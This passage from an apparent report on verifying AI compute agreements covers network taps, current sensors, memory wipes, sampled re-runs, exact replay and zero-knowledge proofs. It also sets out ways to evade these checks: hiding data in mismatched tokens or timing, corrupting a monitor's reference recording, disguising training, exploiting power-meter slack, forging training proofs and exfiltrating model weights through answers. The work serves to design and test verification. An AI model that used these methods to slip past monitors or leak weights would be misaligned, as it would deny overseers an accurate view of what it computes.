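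Both sides have to trust the splitters, but the simplest kind is two glass fibres with their cores fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

The verifier worries that the servers could send hidden messages to the developer's staff outside. Packet headers contain numbers that the sender can choose freely. A sender that encodes one bit per connection by choosing between two such numbers can send about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections a second. The tap therefore replaces these numbers with random ones. If either party alone chose the random numbers, it could hide messages in them, so each commits to its own list before seeing the other's, and the tap combines the two. The tap also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most of the information in their timing.

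### What the taps miss

A tap at the boundary makes it hard to extract the results of a hidden job, especially when they are large, but it doesn't stop anyone from running the job.

The main remaining leak is through the model's answers. When the verifier re-runs a job, small rounding differences between machines can change occasional tokens, so the check has to tolerate some mismatches. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cheater could use this tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. If the example fleet served 2,000 tokens per chip per second, the cheater could leak 20 megabits a second. At that rate, sending out a secretly trained model with 2 trillion parameters, at two bytes each, would take less than three weeks. This worst case assumes that every chip serves customers and the cheater controls every answer. Exact re-running would prevent most of the leakage.

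Many useful results contain much less data than a model. A research team that secretly compares two training methods only needs to send out which one worked better. Faked hardware failures alone could carry about 1,000 bits a day, because the point where an answer breaks off can encode a number. A server might also send signals by radio or through the power line. Cankaya thinks that keeping such leaks below a few kilobits a second is much more realistic than stopping them completely.

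This limits how well taps can verify the promise in the example. Taps would make it difficult to smuggle out a frontier model, but the promise also covers experiments, whose results may fit in a sentence. A hidden model could also do research without leaving the boundary. To detect such work, the verifier needs evidence of what the chips computed.

### The cost target and the unbuilt parts

Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. At $30,000 per chip, the example fleet cost $3 billion, so the limits are $300 million and $30 million. The lower limit is $300 per chip, which has to cover taps, sensors, secure rooms and everything else.

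Storage could use up much of that. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a fleet of 100,000 chips serving customers at full speed would send out 1,260 petabytes a year, which would take about €22.5 million of hard drives to store. Their estimate is deliberately high because it assumes one token per packet and no compression. Better packaging could reduce it by orders of magnitude. The verifier would need only 200 petabytes a year with one hash per packet, or 1.3 petabytes with one hash for every 150 packets.

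Most of the device's parts exist, but nobody has built the whole device. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, used 60 commercial devices to tap and timestamp its trading traffic. Other researchers have built equipment that cleans packet headers at 100 gigabits a second. Cankaya and colleagues simulated their device in software at 39 megabits a second, far below the 320 gigabits a second that the fleet above would send out. They expect a small demonstration to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months.

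Nobody has published what mix of traffic crosses the edge of an AI data centre, and Cankaya's cost estimate fails if total traffic is more than about 100 times the customer traffic. Much of the total is file transfers, logins and system messages, and it is unclear how much of this a developer could reproduce exactly when challenged. The parties would also have to agree on who installs the taps, how to power them, and how a tap can raise an alarm that the other side can't block.

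Training is harder to meter this way because traffic inside a training cluster is so fast that taps might be able to hash only random samples of it. Engineers are still testing whether passive splitters work at those speeds. Without taps inside the cluster, the traffic visible at its boundary is mostly data going in and checkpoints coming out.

### Reading a chip's current

A hidden job draws electricity even if its results never leave the building. Gargiulo showed that a current probe on a single chip can distinguish training from inference, but the method needs examples of the forbidden work, including the disguises a cheater might use. It was weakest against a disguise that trains only a small add-on to a model and mixes the training steps with ordinary inference. A detector built without examples of this disguise caught 48% to 88% of it, depending on the model, until Gargiulo added a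 rule that checks for a brief dip in power. The disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reversed the approach by recording only permitted work and flagging anything that looked different. Kimpson clamped a coil around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The permitted work was reading prompts, generating answers and idling. The prohibited work was training, both openly and in five disguises, such as alternating with inference or running beside it on the same chip.

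A statistical model fitted only to the permitted work scores each five-second window by how unusual it looks. It flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, disguised or not. Kimpson then ran it as a continuous monitor, with a new window every second and an alarm whenever it flagged three of the last five windows. On the test day, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. The episodes lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

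One false alarm every 8.8 hours is an excellent rate for a single chip, but sensors on all 100,000 chips in the example fleet would together raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour. To limit the fleet to one an hour, each sensor could raise only one about every 11 years.

However, one false alarm is too few to estimate the true rate precisely. By the usual statistics for rare events, the fleet could have anywhere from about 300 to 63,000 false alarms an hour. The test also provides less evidence about busy chips than idle ones, because only half an hour of the 8.8 hours was spent serving. The false alarm came during idle time. With no alarms during serving, Kimpson can say with 95% confidence only that the rate for a busy chip is below 6.3 an hour.

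Combining the sensors' readings might help. If false alarms occurred independently and lasted a minute each, about 190 of the 100,000 sensors would be giving false alarms at any moment, and a hidden job on 1,200 chips would stand out against that. But false alarms may not be independent, because a software update could change the current on thousands of chips at once, and Kimpson tested only one chip.

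An alarm means that the work didn't match the declaration, not necessarily that the chip was training a model. Undeclared scientific computing set off the monitor almost continuously, and so did a training run that discarded all its results. In the example fleet, such sensors would work best on chips declared as idle or serving customers, which account for about 62% of the chip-hours, because the other chips may be training models legitimately.

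Even as a test of serving customers, this was an easy case. Kimpson used one small model of 168 million parameters, while a real company serves many models under changing loads and would have to record them all. None of the disguises had been tuned to evade the detector, and the test left out the disguise that Gargiulo had the most difficulty with.

### How a bad reference recording fails

The verifier has to record the permitted work on the developer's own chips, so the developer could corrupt the recording. Kimpson tested what happens when the recording is corrupted.

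The recording has two parts. The model learns what permitted work looks like from the first part. The second part sets the alarm threshold, which Kimpson placed so that 5% of that part's windows scored above it. If the developer secretly trains an AI model during 5% of the second part, those windows get the highest scores and the threshold rises into their range. Later training then scores no higher than the threshold, so the monitor raises no alarm. Adding 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to a 28-minute recording was enough to make the monitor miss the best-disguised job completely.

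The verifier would not notice the fault, because a higher threshold produces fewer false alarms and makes the broken monitor look better than the working one. Testing the monitor with undisguised training did not reveal the fault either, because such training scores higher than disguised training and still set off the alarm in more than 99% of windows. A useful test job has to resemble permitted work as closely as a cheater's job would.

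An honest omission can be easier to notice. When Kimpson left idle time out of both parts, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time, which no inspector would overlook. But when idle time was missing only from the first part, the threshold rose to accommodate it, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes. A test with open training would have exposed this fault, since the monitor flagged only 0.17% of open training.

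Inspectors therefore need to control the recording, for example by loading the software themselves. They should also record over several days, because using a short recording from one day caused 29% of the normal inference from other days to be flagged.

### How much a power meter can rule out

Recording the fine pattern of the current requires a sensor on every chip. Baker and colleagues suggest a cheaper way to count chip-hours, using ordinary electricity meters on each server's power distribution unit, protected by tamper-evident packaging and cameras. A meter should easily distinguish a server at full load from one that is switched off, but it is much worse at showing how much work a server did.

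Operations don't all use the same amount of energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured an Nvidia A100 and found that one operation took between 0.8 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mostly depending on the number format. Even within one 16-bit format, the energy per operation varied from 1.1 to 2.2 picojoules, depending on the numbers being multiplied.

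A cheater can exploit this range by declaring work that could honestly have used 2.2 picojoules per operation, doing it with 1.1, and using the difference for hidden work in a lower-energy 8-bit format. In the worst case, the declared work fills 42% of the chip's time. Hidden work fills the other 58% and runs twice as fast in 8-bit format, so it amounts to 116% of what the chip could have done in 16-bit format over the whole period. The meter reading would still be consistent with an honest declaration.

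That figure is an upper limit. It combines the conditions that most help a cheater, even if no real job could meet them all. But Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that hid at least 41%. If the verifier can re-run the declared work under the same conditions and measure its energy, the limit falls to 5.9% in the most favourable case. For the example fleet, 5.9% is 2 million chip-hours a fortnight, six times what the developer can leave unexplained and still prove it kept its promise.

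A low meter reading also isn't enough to establish that a chip was idle. Allowing for meter error, the A100's idle power could vary by 41 watts. At 0.51 picojoules per hidden operation, running at the chip's full 16-bit speed of 312 trillion operations a second would take another 159 watts. So a meter could miss hidden work using up to 26% of the capacity of a chip declared idle. Across the 2.4 million idle chip-hours in the example, that comes to about 620,000, again more than the developer can leave unexplained. The real risk is smaller, because 0.51 picojoules is the energy needed to multiply zeros, and useful work takes more.

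### Challenging and wiping memory

An AI model needs memory as well as electricity, so a verifier can also check where the data is held. In a memory challenge, the verifier requests the contents of randomly chosen memory locations and times the answers. A server reads its own main memory in about 0.1 to 0.2 microseconds. Fetching the same data from another server takes 1 to 2 microseconds, even over a fast network. A late answer therefore suggests the data was not in the server's own main memory.

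The timing difference is small, but Cankaya calculates that a device at the server's network connection could measure it, because the delay there varies by no more than a few tenths of a microsecond on a well-tuned system. Measuring it from behind several network switches would be harder. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can tell one server's memory from another's, and treats memory challenges as an optional addition to the taps.

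The same method can show that a machine has no room for anything hidden. The verifier has the machine fill all its memory with random-looking data that can't be compressed, which wipes whatever was there before. The verifier then asks for pieces of the data under a deadline. A machine that kept a secret model would have to leave out some of the data, and would eventually fail to answer in time.

Wipes and taps support each other. If inspectors wipe a cluster every fortnight, a hidden training run that takes longer than that has to send its weights out before the wipe and bring them back afterwards, or start again. The taps restrict sending the weights out, but bringing them back in is easier because the tap design doesn't limit hidden messages in incoming data.

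Amodo Design, an engineering company that works on verification hardware, has tested such a wipe, which samdorey describes in *Memory Wipes*. Sending 500 terabytes of random data over the network to fill a full rack would take two to three hours, even at 400 gigabits a second. Instead, the verifier sends a short starting value, and the machine generates the rest itself by repeated hashing. Most values depend on earlier ones, so a cheater that deleted a value would have to redo a long series of hashes to restore it. This would take at least 65,536 hashes, but the processor in the test could compute only about 40,900 in the one millisecond allowed for an answer.

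The first full demonstration used a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card. It wiped an attached solid-state drive and more than 1,900 of the Pi's 2,000 megabytes of main memory. The engineers then measured how fast a server with H200 chips could generate and store the data needed for a wipe. From this they project that wiping a compute tray of Nvidia's larger GB200 system would take 43 minutes, excluding the disks. This estimate replaces an earlier one that omitted part of the security requirement.

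With the disks, the same tray could take more than 24 hours. The engineers' test drive was advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second but averaged about 160 over a full terabyte, because only a small part of such a drive is fast.

In the example fleet, a 43-minute wipe once a fortnight would take up about 72,000 chip-hours, or 0.2% of the total. A 24-hour wipe would take up 2.4 million, as much as all the idle time in the accounts. A data centre that kept its disks apart from its AI servers could avoid most of this lost time, and Amodo plans to study such layouts.

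Some memory always stays unwiped because it holds the wiping program, the operating system, the drivers and certain keys. Amodo aims to keep this below one gigabyte in total, which is too little for a frontier model but enough for code, notes or a small model. The engineers also haven't yet worked out how to wipe the memory in the network switches.

All connected machines have to hold the random data at the same time. Otherwise a cheater could move the hidden model to a neighbouring machine while inspectors wiped the first. The one-millisecond deadline doesn't prevent this, because fetching data from another server takes only a few microseconds. Until someone can reliably measure a delay that short, inspectors would have to wipe the whole group at once or unplug the cables between machines.

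### Keeping spare chips busy

A wipe provides evidence about only one moment, but the accounts must cover every idle hour. One way to do this is to keep the spare capacity busy with harmless work that the verifier can check.

The verifier could leave an idle chip's memory full and keep sending challenges. *notes on software based compute usage verification* calls a more ambitious version a memory exhaustion protocol. It aims to make it very probable that a chip is caught if it computes anything other than its assigned task at any time. The post attempts a formal definition, which it describes as too restrictive, and leaves out communication between several chips, the most likely way for a cheater to get around the check. Cankaya cites a forthcoming paper, *Computational accounting*, that takes a similar approach. An outside auditor would supply data to fill all of a machine's memory, including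 the small caches next to the processor, then ask for random pieces under a deadline.

The other option is proof of work, in which a chip solves puzzles that are hard to compute but easy to check. If an otherwise idle chip delivers as many solutions as it can compute at full speed, it has no capacity left for other work. But this wastes electricity. At 1 kilowatt per chip, filling the example fleet's idle time would take 2.4 million kilowatt-hours a fortnight. Constant use also wears out spare chips sooner.

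It would be better if the chip's real work could serve as the proof. Scher and Thiergart hope for such methods for common uses of AI chips and estimate that they would take two to six years to develop. An existing scheme called Pearl has computers multiply large tables of numbers, the main operation in AI, and checks that they did. But according to *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026), it doesn't check whether the numbers came from an AI model. An auditor could use such a proof to confirm that a chip had been busy, but would still need to find out what it had been working on.

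## Re-running samples and proving computations

An auditor can check what a chip was working on by re-running a job from the log. This check is useful because even an intact log, with every hash in order, can describe work that never took place. But a re-run can take as much compute as the original job, so the auditor can re-run only a sample of jobs.

### How many entries to check

Suppose a fraction f of the entries is false. A single random check misses them with probability 1 − f, and n independent checks all miss them with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. So:

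probability of catching at least one false entry = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the entries are false, 300 checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one. If 0.1% are false, it takes about 3,000 checks. In general, a 95% chance requires about 3 ÷ f checks, where f is the fraction of entries that are false.

The size of the log hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. The auditor should weight the draw by chip-hours, so that f is the share of chip-hours that is falsely labelled. In the example fleet, 0.32 million falsely labelled chip-hours, just under 1% of the total, would cover the difference between 19% and the promised 20%. About 300 weighted checks would have a 94% chance of catching a falsehood of that size.

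The rule assumes that every workload is in the log, so sampling can't replace heartbeats, power meters and network taps.

It also assumes that the auditor recognises a false entry when checking it. If the auditor recognises only half of the false entries it checks, it needs 600 checks instead of 300. To measure the recognition rate, the auditor can have someone plant false entries and count how many the checks detect.

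False alarms can also make an accurate log look false. If a check wrongly fails 1% of accurate entries, 300 checks of an accurate log will produce about three failures, the same number a perfect check would find if 1% of the log were false. Much of the research on re-running is therefore about making the comparison more exact.

### Re-running part of a training run

To re-run part of the training, the auditor needs a checkpoint and the optimiser state, which includes running averages of earlier updates. The auditor also needs the training code, the data in the order used in training, and the random seeds, which are the numbers the software uses to generate its random choices. The developer should already have deposited hashes of the dataset and checkpoints. The auditor then trains from one checkpoint to the next and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones.

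The computing time needed to re-run samples depends on how far apart the checkpoints are. Suppose the example training run of 67 million chip-hours takes a million steps, each of which updates the weights once, and the developer saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Re-running one segment takes 67,000 chip-hours, so 300 segments would take 20 million, or 30% of the original run. Re-running 300 single steps would take only 20,000 chip-hours, but the developer would have to keep the weights from every step, which at 4 terabytes per step comes to 4 million terabytes.

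A rolling window avoids most of this storage. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) suggests that the developer keep the weights from recent steps and that the auditor issue challenges during training. A window of 100 steps would take 400 terabytes in the example, not counting the optimiser state. To check an older step, the auditor would have to re-run training from the nearest permanent checkpoint before it.

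A re-run can also expose a developer that hides chip-hours by under-reporting its utilisation. If the developer achieves 40% but reports 30%, re-running a step on the same kind of chip will take a quarter less time than the log records. The comparison is only approximate, because a small test cluster doesn't reproduce the network delays of a large one.

Researchers first developed such checks to settle disputes over who had trained a model. In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, in which the developer keeps checkpoints and a record of the data used between them. The verifier re-runs the steps with the largest weight changes and accepts small differences in the result, because different chips round differently.

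That tolerance proved to be a weakness. In 2022, Rui Zhang and colleagues forged proofs by inventing checkpoints and then constructing data that appeared to lead from one to the next. In 2023, a group that included some of the original inventors described further attacks. A cheater can make the changes between checkpoints smaller than the tolerance, so that almost any re-run passes. A verifier who checks only the largest changes will also miss forgeries among the smaller changes.

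Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud fixed some of these problems in 2023 with proof-of-training-data. The developer can no longer freely choose the random starting weights or the data order, which makes it harder to work backwards from a finished model to a false training history. The verifier also tests whether each checkpoint predicts its supposedly most recent training data better than other data, because models briefly memorise recent examples. This test takes much less compute than retraining and caught the known attacks on proof-of-learning, but a cheater could still add a small amount of undeclared data, perhaps enough to plant a backdoor. Shavit's weight snapshots rely on the same kind of transcript and have the same weakness.

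### Why the same program gives different numbers

Chips round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. It rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

AI chips add up thousands of products at a time, in an order that depends on the chip's circuits, the software version, and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip processes together. Different orders can give slightly different sums. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that small difference can change which one the model picks. Every later token depends on that choice, so the rest of the answer may differ too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large model received the same prompt 1,000 times, always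 with the most likely token selected, and produced 80 different answers.

A developer can use these differences to hide cheating. Suppose the example developer declares that it serves customers with a full-precision model but secretly uses a compressed version that needs 20% fewer chips. That would free 3.7 million chip-hours a fortnight, enough to raise the share for stronger models from 19% to 30%. The auditor has to tell whether differences in the answers come from compression or from ordinary rounding.

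### Allowing for small differences

Karvonen and colleagues do this by having the auditor reproduce the random noise that the software adds on purpose. A language model scores every possible token, and the software typically adds noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. If the auditor uses the same seed, the noise is identical, so any remaining disagreement comes from how the scores were calculated. More than 98% of tokens then match in an honest re-run.

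When a token differs from the one the auditor's own copy of the model would have picked, the auditor calculates how far its score falls below that token's score. A small gap suggests rounding, while a large gap suggests a different model. The auditor averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest re-runs. The auditor can also feed the whole answer into the model at once, which typically processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generating it token by token.

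The tests covered three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, and about a million tokens from each set-up. With 300 tokens of output, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits per weight from the original. Detecting a subtler change, storing the model's working memory of the conversation in 8-bit format, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

The method worked less well when the auditor had to accept answers from several kinds of chip. For the largest model, the simple average of the gaps could not reliably detect a slight change in the amount of random noise, although another way of combining them could. The auditor's test is therefore much more sensitive when the developer declares its exact set-up.

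Karvonen and colleagues also tested compact fingerprints of the model's internal calculations and used them to detect 4-bit compression from just two tokens. But a developer could write any text, run it through the right model and produce a valid fingerprint, so the fingerprint doesn't show that the model generated the text or that a customer asked for it.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same scoring against a thief who controls the servers and hides model weights in ordinary answers by exploiting the tolerance for mismatched tokens. On a model with 30 billion parameters, the method reduced the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of what was otherwise possible, so a theft that would have taken one day would take more than 200 days.

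This may be enough to protect weights, since a stolen model loses value as newer ones appear, but not to block the much smaller results of hidden experiments.

Developers also have their own reasons to run such checks. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that stopped the most likely tokens from being selected and went undetected for weeks.

### Exact replay

Much of the apparent noise is predictable. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran unmodified inference software on rented Nvidia chips and got results that matched to the last bit whenever the set-up was the same, even across different physical chips of the same model. The one exception was certain software for compressed models that adds numbers in whatever order they arrive.

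Cankaya lists five things that the developer has to record:

- the exact chip model
- the weights, in the number format used
- how the software divided the model among chips
- all software versions, including custom code
- the batch size at each step

The last item changes constantly but takes only one number per step. The auditor also needs the prompt, the seed and the sampling settings. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) adds details such as the driver version, the order of requests and the contents of the server's cache. Even a complete record doesn't guarantee an exact match, but it makes a failed replay easier to diagnose. The log that Dean and Larsen propose has no fields for most of this, so each entry would need a link to a separate replay record.

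The auditor doesn't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote software that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates every rounding decision of four Nvidia chips. In one test of a small model's attention layer, which compares tokens with one another, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate numbers exactly. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) did the same for matrix multiplication on three generations of Nvidia chips. Matrix multiplication is the main operation in both training and inference.

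Imitating the rounding is slow, but the sampling rule keeps the total amount of computation small. Cankaya considers a model with 100 billion active parameters and a check of 3,200 conversations averaging 6,000 tokens, which gives a 96% chance of catching a developer that misreports 0.1% of its records. The arithmetic alone would keep about three server processors busy for a day, and imitating the rounding as well would raise that to at least 30. An H100 could do the arithmetic without the imitation in under three hours at 40% utilisation.

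Exact replay can reveal hidden work as well as false answers. If a developer adds undeclared requests to a batch, the larger batch can change the rounding of the declared ones. But in Cankaya's tests, some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results, and batch size stopped affecting the processing of prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. Some developers also use software that makes results independent of batch size, which makes replay easier but removes this evidence of hidden requests.

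Developers can also design their systems to be reproducible. *EigenAI* (2026) fixes the software versions and forbids operations whose order can vary, so the auditor only has to compare two files. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) replaces rounded decimals with whole numbers and gets identical results on two different families of processor. Its speed tests compare the method only with its own slow reference version, so the method's speed relative to ordinary inference remains unclear.

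Training is harder to replay than inference because the backward pass more often uses operations whose order varies, and because thousands of chips have to combine their results. Cankaya tested only inference, on Nvidia chips, and the imitation software doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which most frontier models are. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the slowdown from exactly reproducible training at 1.6% to 8.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100s. If developers also split individual layers among chips, today's reproducible settings reduce communication speed between those chips by 64% to 89%.

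### Re-running without exposing secrets

The auditor needs the developer's weights, code and customer data to repeat a job, but the developer may not want the auditor to see them. In a domestic audit, the auditor could work on the developer's computers. Those computers might return the recorded result without recomputing it, but planted false entries would reveal this, because they would pass when they should fail.

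Rival states need a stricter arrangement. In Cankaya's design, the prover answers challenges to the network-tap hashes in a secure environment with no outside connection. Powerful AI chips re-run the work there, while small, simple computers hash the records and compare the results. Neither side trusts the other's computers, so the same checks are done by three computers, one each from the prover, the verifier and a third party. The environment releases a result only if all three agree.

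If the prover's computer falsely reports a match, the verifier's computer will report a mismatch. The verifier's computer might be used to leak secrets, but it can send only an answer in a format agreed beforehand. If that answer is just "pass" or "fail", 3,000 checks reveal at most 3,000 bits, or 375 bytes.

Requiring agreement also means that one faulty or dishonestly run computer can block a result. The parties would then know that something was wrong but not who was responsible, so they would need an agreed way to investigate.

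A few servers might be enough to re-run samples of inference. Re-running training would take more hardware, because the weights of the example model alone would fill the memory of 50 H100s, and the optimiser state and intermediate results need much more. An exact replay might also have to use the same arrangement of hardware as the original cluster.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball, and a colour-blind friend doubts that they differ. Your friend hides both behind their back, swaps them or not, and shows them to you again. You say whether they swapped. If the balls were identical, you could only guess, and your chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. Your friend is eventually convinced that the balls differ without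 learning which is red.

To prove a computation, the prover turns the computation's steps into equations and commits to the numbers in them. Random tests then check many equations at once. The mathematics spreads an error so widely that a false computation would almost certainly fail the tests. In many systems, the software derives the tests from a hash of the commitments, so the prover can send the whole proof as a file.

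Until recently, proving computations was far too slow for large language models. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, a much faster system. The provider first commits to a model's weights, and FlashProve then proves that this model produced a particular answer. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

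*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports test results for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active. One H100 can prove about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference on average, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load.

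The table applies the average to the example fleet, which uses 18.5 million chip-hours a fortnight to serve customers. The last two rows assume that the model has 400 billion active parameters and that proving time grows in proportion to that number.

| Check | Extra chip-hours per fortnight | Compared with the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Prove every answer | 1,330 million | 40 times its capacity |
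| Prove 1% of answers | 13.3 million | 40% |
| Re-run 1% of answers | 185,000 | 0.6% |
| Prove 3,000 random requests | About 180 | Negligible |
| Re-run 3,000 random requests | About 2 | Negligible |

Proving every answer is impossible for this fleet. It would also add little to the accounts, because the proofs would cover only the declared answers and a chip could do hidden work between them. Proving a sample of 3,000 is feasible, though, and neither side would then need the guarded room with three computers. The best use of zero-knowledge proofs in compute accounting is therefore to keep sampled checks private.

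The proofs also depend on the software being correct. Anthropic's team used the proof assistant Lean to prove that one version of the verifier accepts only statements covered by its security theorem. The team warns that the paper, the Lean version and the working code may not match exactly. An auditor would want independent experts to check this before relying on the system.

### Proving training

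Training is much harder to prove because it involves long sequences of updates, each dependent on the last. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a system that took about 250 seconds to prove one small fine-tuning step on a model with 13 billion parameters. Baker and colleagues estimated that using existing methods to prove training would multiply its cost by about 500,000.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think they can avoid most of this overhead. In their design, the developer commits to the data, the initial weights and the model's structure before training. During training, it also commits to selected intermediate results at every step, while taps hash the traffic between servers. The auditor then challenges random steps, without ever seeing the model's structure. The developer re-runs each challenged step on its own chips and supplies the intermediate numbers. The proof system checks that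 these numbers match the commitments and that a random sample of the calculations is correct.

They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1 405B, mostly to make the calculations reproducible. The estimate excludes the cost of producing the proofs. They expect a deployable proof of concept in about three years, compared with six to ten for specially designed chips.

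Nobody has built the system, and its inventors list 13 open problems. The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres, so it could not verify the example run. The three-year estimate is plausible for a demonstration on a simple model, but frontier developers would need several of the missing extensions.

### Whether to verify inference first

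The tools for inference are much further ahead than those for training, so some researchers would start there and use them to prevent training. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that either of two measures would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms. If inspectors wiped the servers' memory every few minutes, a developer could not get new checkpoints out in time to use them. Re-running outputs could also limit hidden messages to less than 0.01% of the channel's capacity, too little to send out the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. By the post's guess, finding a way around either measure would take at least a year.

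Cankaya's system overview supports the same order for a different reason. If re-running samples can account for all the traffic well enough to catch an approved model doing forbidden work, it should also expose unapproved models and secret training.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would start with the main training run, because every later version of a model comes from it. An auditor who checks only inference can confirm that a particular model gave an answer, but not how much compute or what data went into it, so a rule with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would still depend on the developer's own figures.

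The measures against training are also further from ready than the inference-first case suggests. Amodo projects that wiping one tray of servers would take 43 minutes, not counting the disks, so a wipe every few minutes is not yet feasible. Rinberg and colleagues' limit of 0.5% is 50 times the 0.01% target, if the two percentages measure the same thing. Exact replay could close much of that gap, but only for systems that record everything the replay needs.

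For an agreement that bans large training runs, inference is still the better place to start, because every permitted workload should then be one that inspectors can replay. Starting with inference also makes sense for the promise in the example, which allows some training, because more than half of the fleet's chip-hours supposedly go to customers and a false label there would hide the most work. A limit on the compute behind each model needs training checks from the beginning, even if for now they consist of a few re-run steps and a tolerance that a skilled cheater could exploit.

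## Reconciling the totals and handling discrepancies

After re-running a sample of jobs, the auditor must add up the chip-hours and decide how many of the fleet's 33.6 million the developer has really explained, and then what to do about the rest.

Baker and colleagues define compute accounting as verifying both how much compute a prover used and that its declared uses account for a high fraction of it. Heim and colleagues had used the term only for estimating how much compute a cloud customer consumed. The newer definition adds a comparison between the compute the chips supplied and the compute the declared work needed.

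For a two-week period, the auditor might close the books like this:

1. Start from the register and adjust for changes. If 500 new chips arrive halfway through, they add 84,000 chip-hours.
2. Credit each declared workload with the chip-hours it should have needed, which may be fewer than the developer logged.
3. Credit idle time only where repair tickets, power readings or memory checks support it.
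4. Reduce the credits by the share of entries that failed the random checks.
5. Enter the remainder as unexplained and add it to a running total.

The remainder can also be negative. If the declared work adds up to 103% of capacity, the developer has counted some jobs twice or exaggerated their size, perhaps to hide other work.

### Showing that a run did not happen

A job that never ran leaves no records, so a developer can't prove its absence by producing them, as it could for a job that did run. It can instead subtract the verified uses from the total chip-hours available. If too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run, the run can't have happened on those chips. Scher and Thiergart describe this argument and caution that it is hard to make with most methods of classifying workloads.

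Suppose the developer says that a site with 20,000 H100s, which serves customers, hosted no training run of 10²⁵ FLOP or more in the past 26 weeks. The site had 87 million chip-hours over that period. At 40% utilisation, a 10²⁵ FLOP run would need 6.9 million of them, or 8%, so the auditor has to verify that about 92% of the capacity went to something else. Larger runs are easier to rule out because they need more of the site's capacity. A 10²⁶ FLOP run would need 69 million chip-hours, so verifying just over 20% of the capacity would be enough.

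The subtraction fails if a training run is falsely labelled and counted among the verified uses, or if the developer divides the run between sites. Four sites could each do 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in their unexplained hours and together complete a 10²⁵ FLOP run, so the auditor should add up the remainders from every site the developer controls. Undeclared sites could contribute too. To allow for this, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could set separate limits for known and hidden sites, each at half the forbidden amount.

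Some rules take less work to verify. Checking a cap on how many chips a company owns requires only a complete inventory. If a company promises to run a certain safety test, or to serve customers with the model they are paying for, the auditor only has to check that those jobs took place.

### Crediting repeated work

Before crediting a workload, the auditor has to decide how much computing it needed, which depends on whether repeated calculations count. In training, the backward pass uses intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so the software often discards some and calculates them again. Baker and colleagues therefore distinguish "model" operations, which count each calculation once, from "hardware" operations, which include the repeats.

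The example training run takes 9.6 × 10²⁵ model FLOP, at 6 per parameter for each token. If the software repeats the whole forward pass, the chips perform 8 FLOP per parameter for each token, or 1.28 × 10²⁶ in total. An auditor who measured the chips' operations would then find 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP more than the developer declared, even though the developer had been honest. But if the auditor accepted without checking that the software repeats the whole pass, a developer that had stored the results instead could hide 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of other work.

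One solution is to count hours instead of operations. The auditor divides the declared model operations by the chip's peak speed and by the best utilisation that such a job could realistically reach. At 50% utilisation, the auditor credits the example run with 53 million chip-hours. If the developer managed only 40%, the run used 67 million, and more than 13 million legitimate chip-hours stay unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could assume a lower utilisation, or help the developer's engineers reach the higher one.

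Alternatively, the auditor can estimate hardware operations from power use and agree in advance on a maximum ratio of hardware operations to model operations. This suits inference, which normally has no repeats. A rule against repeats would make training considerably less efficient.

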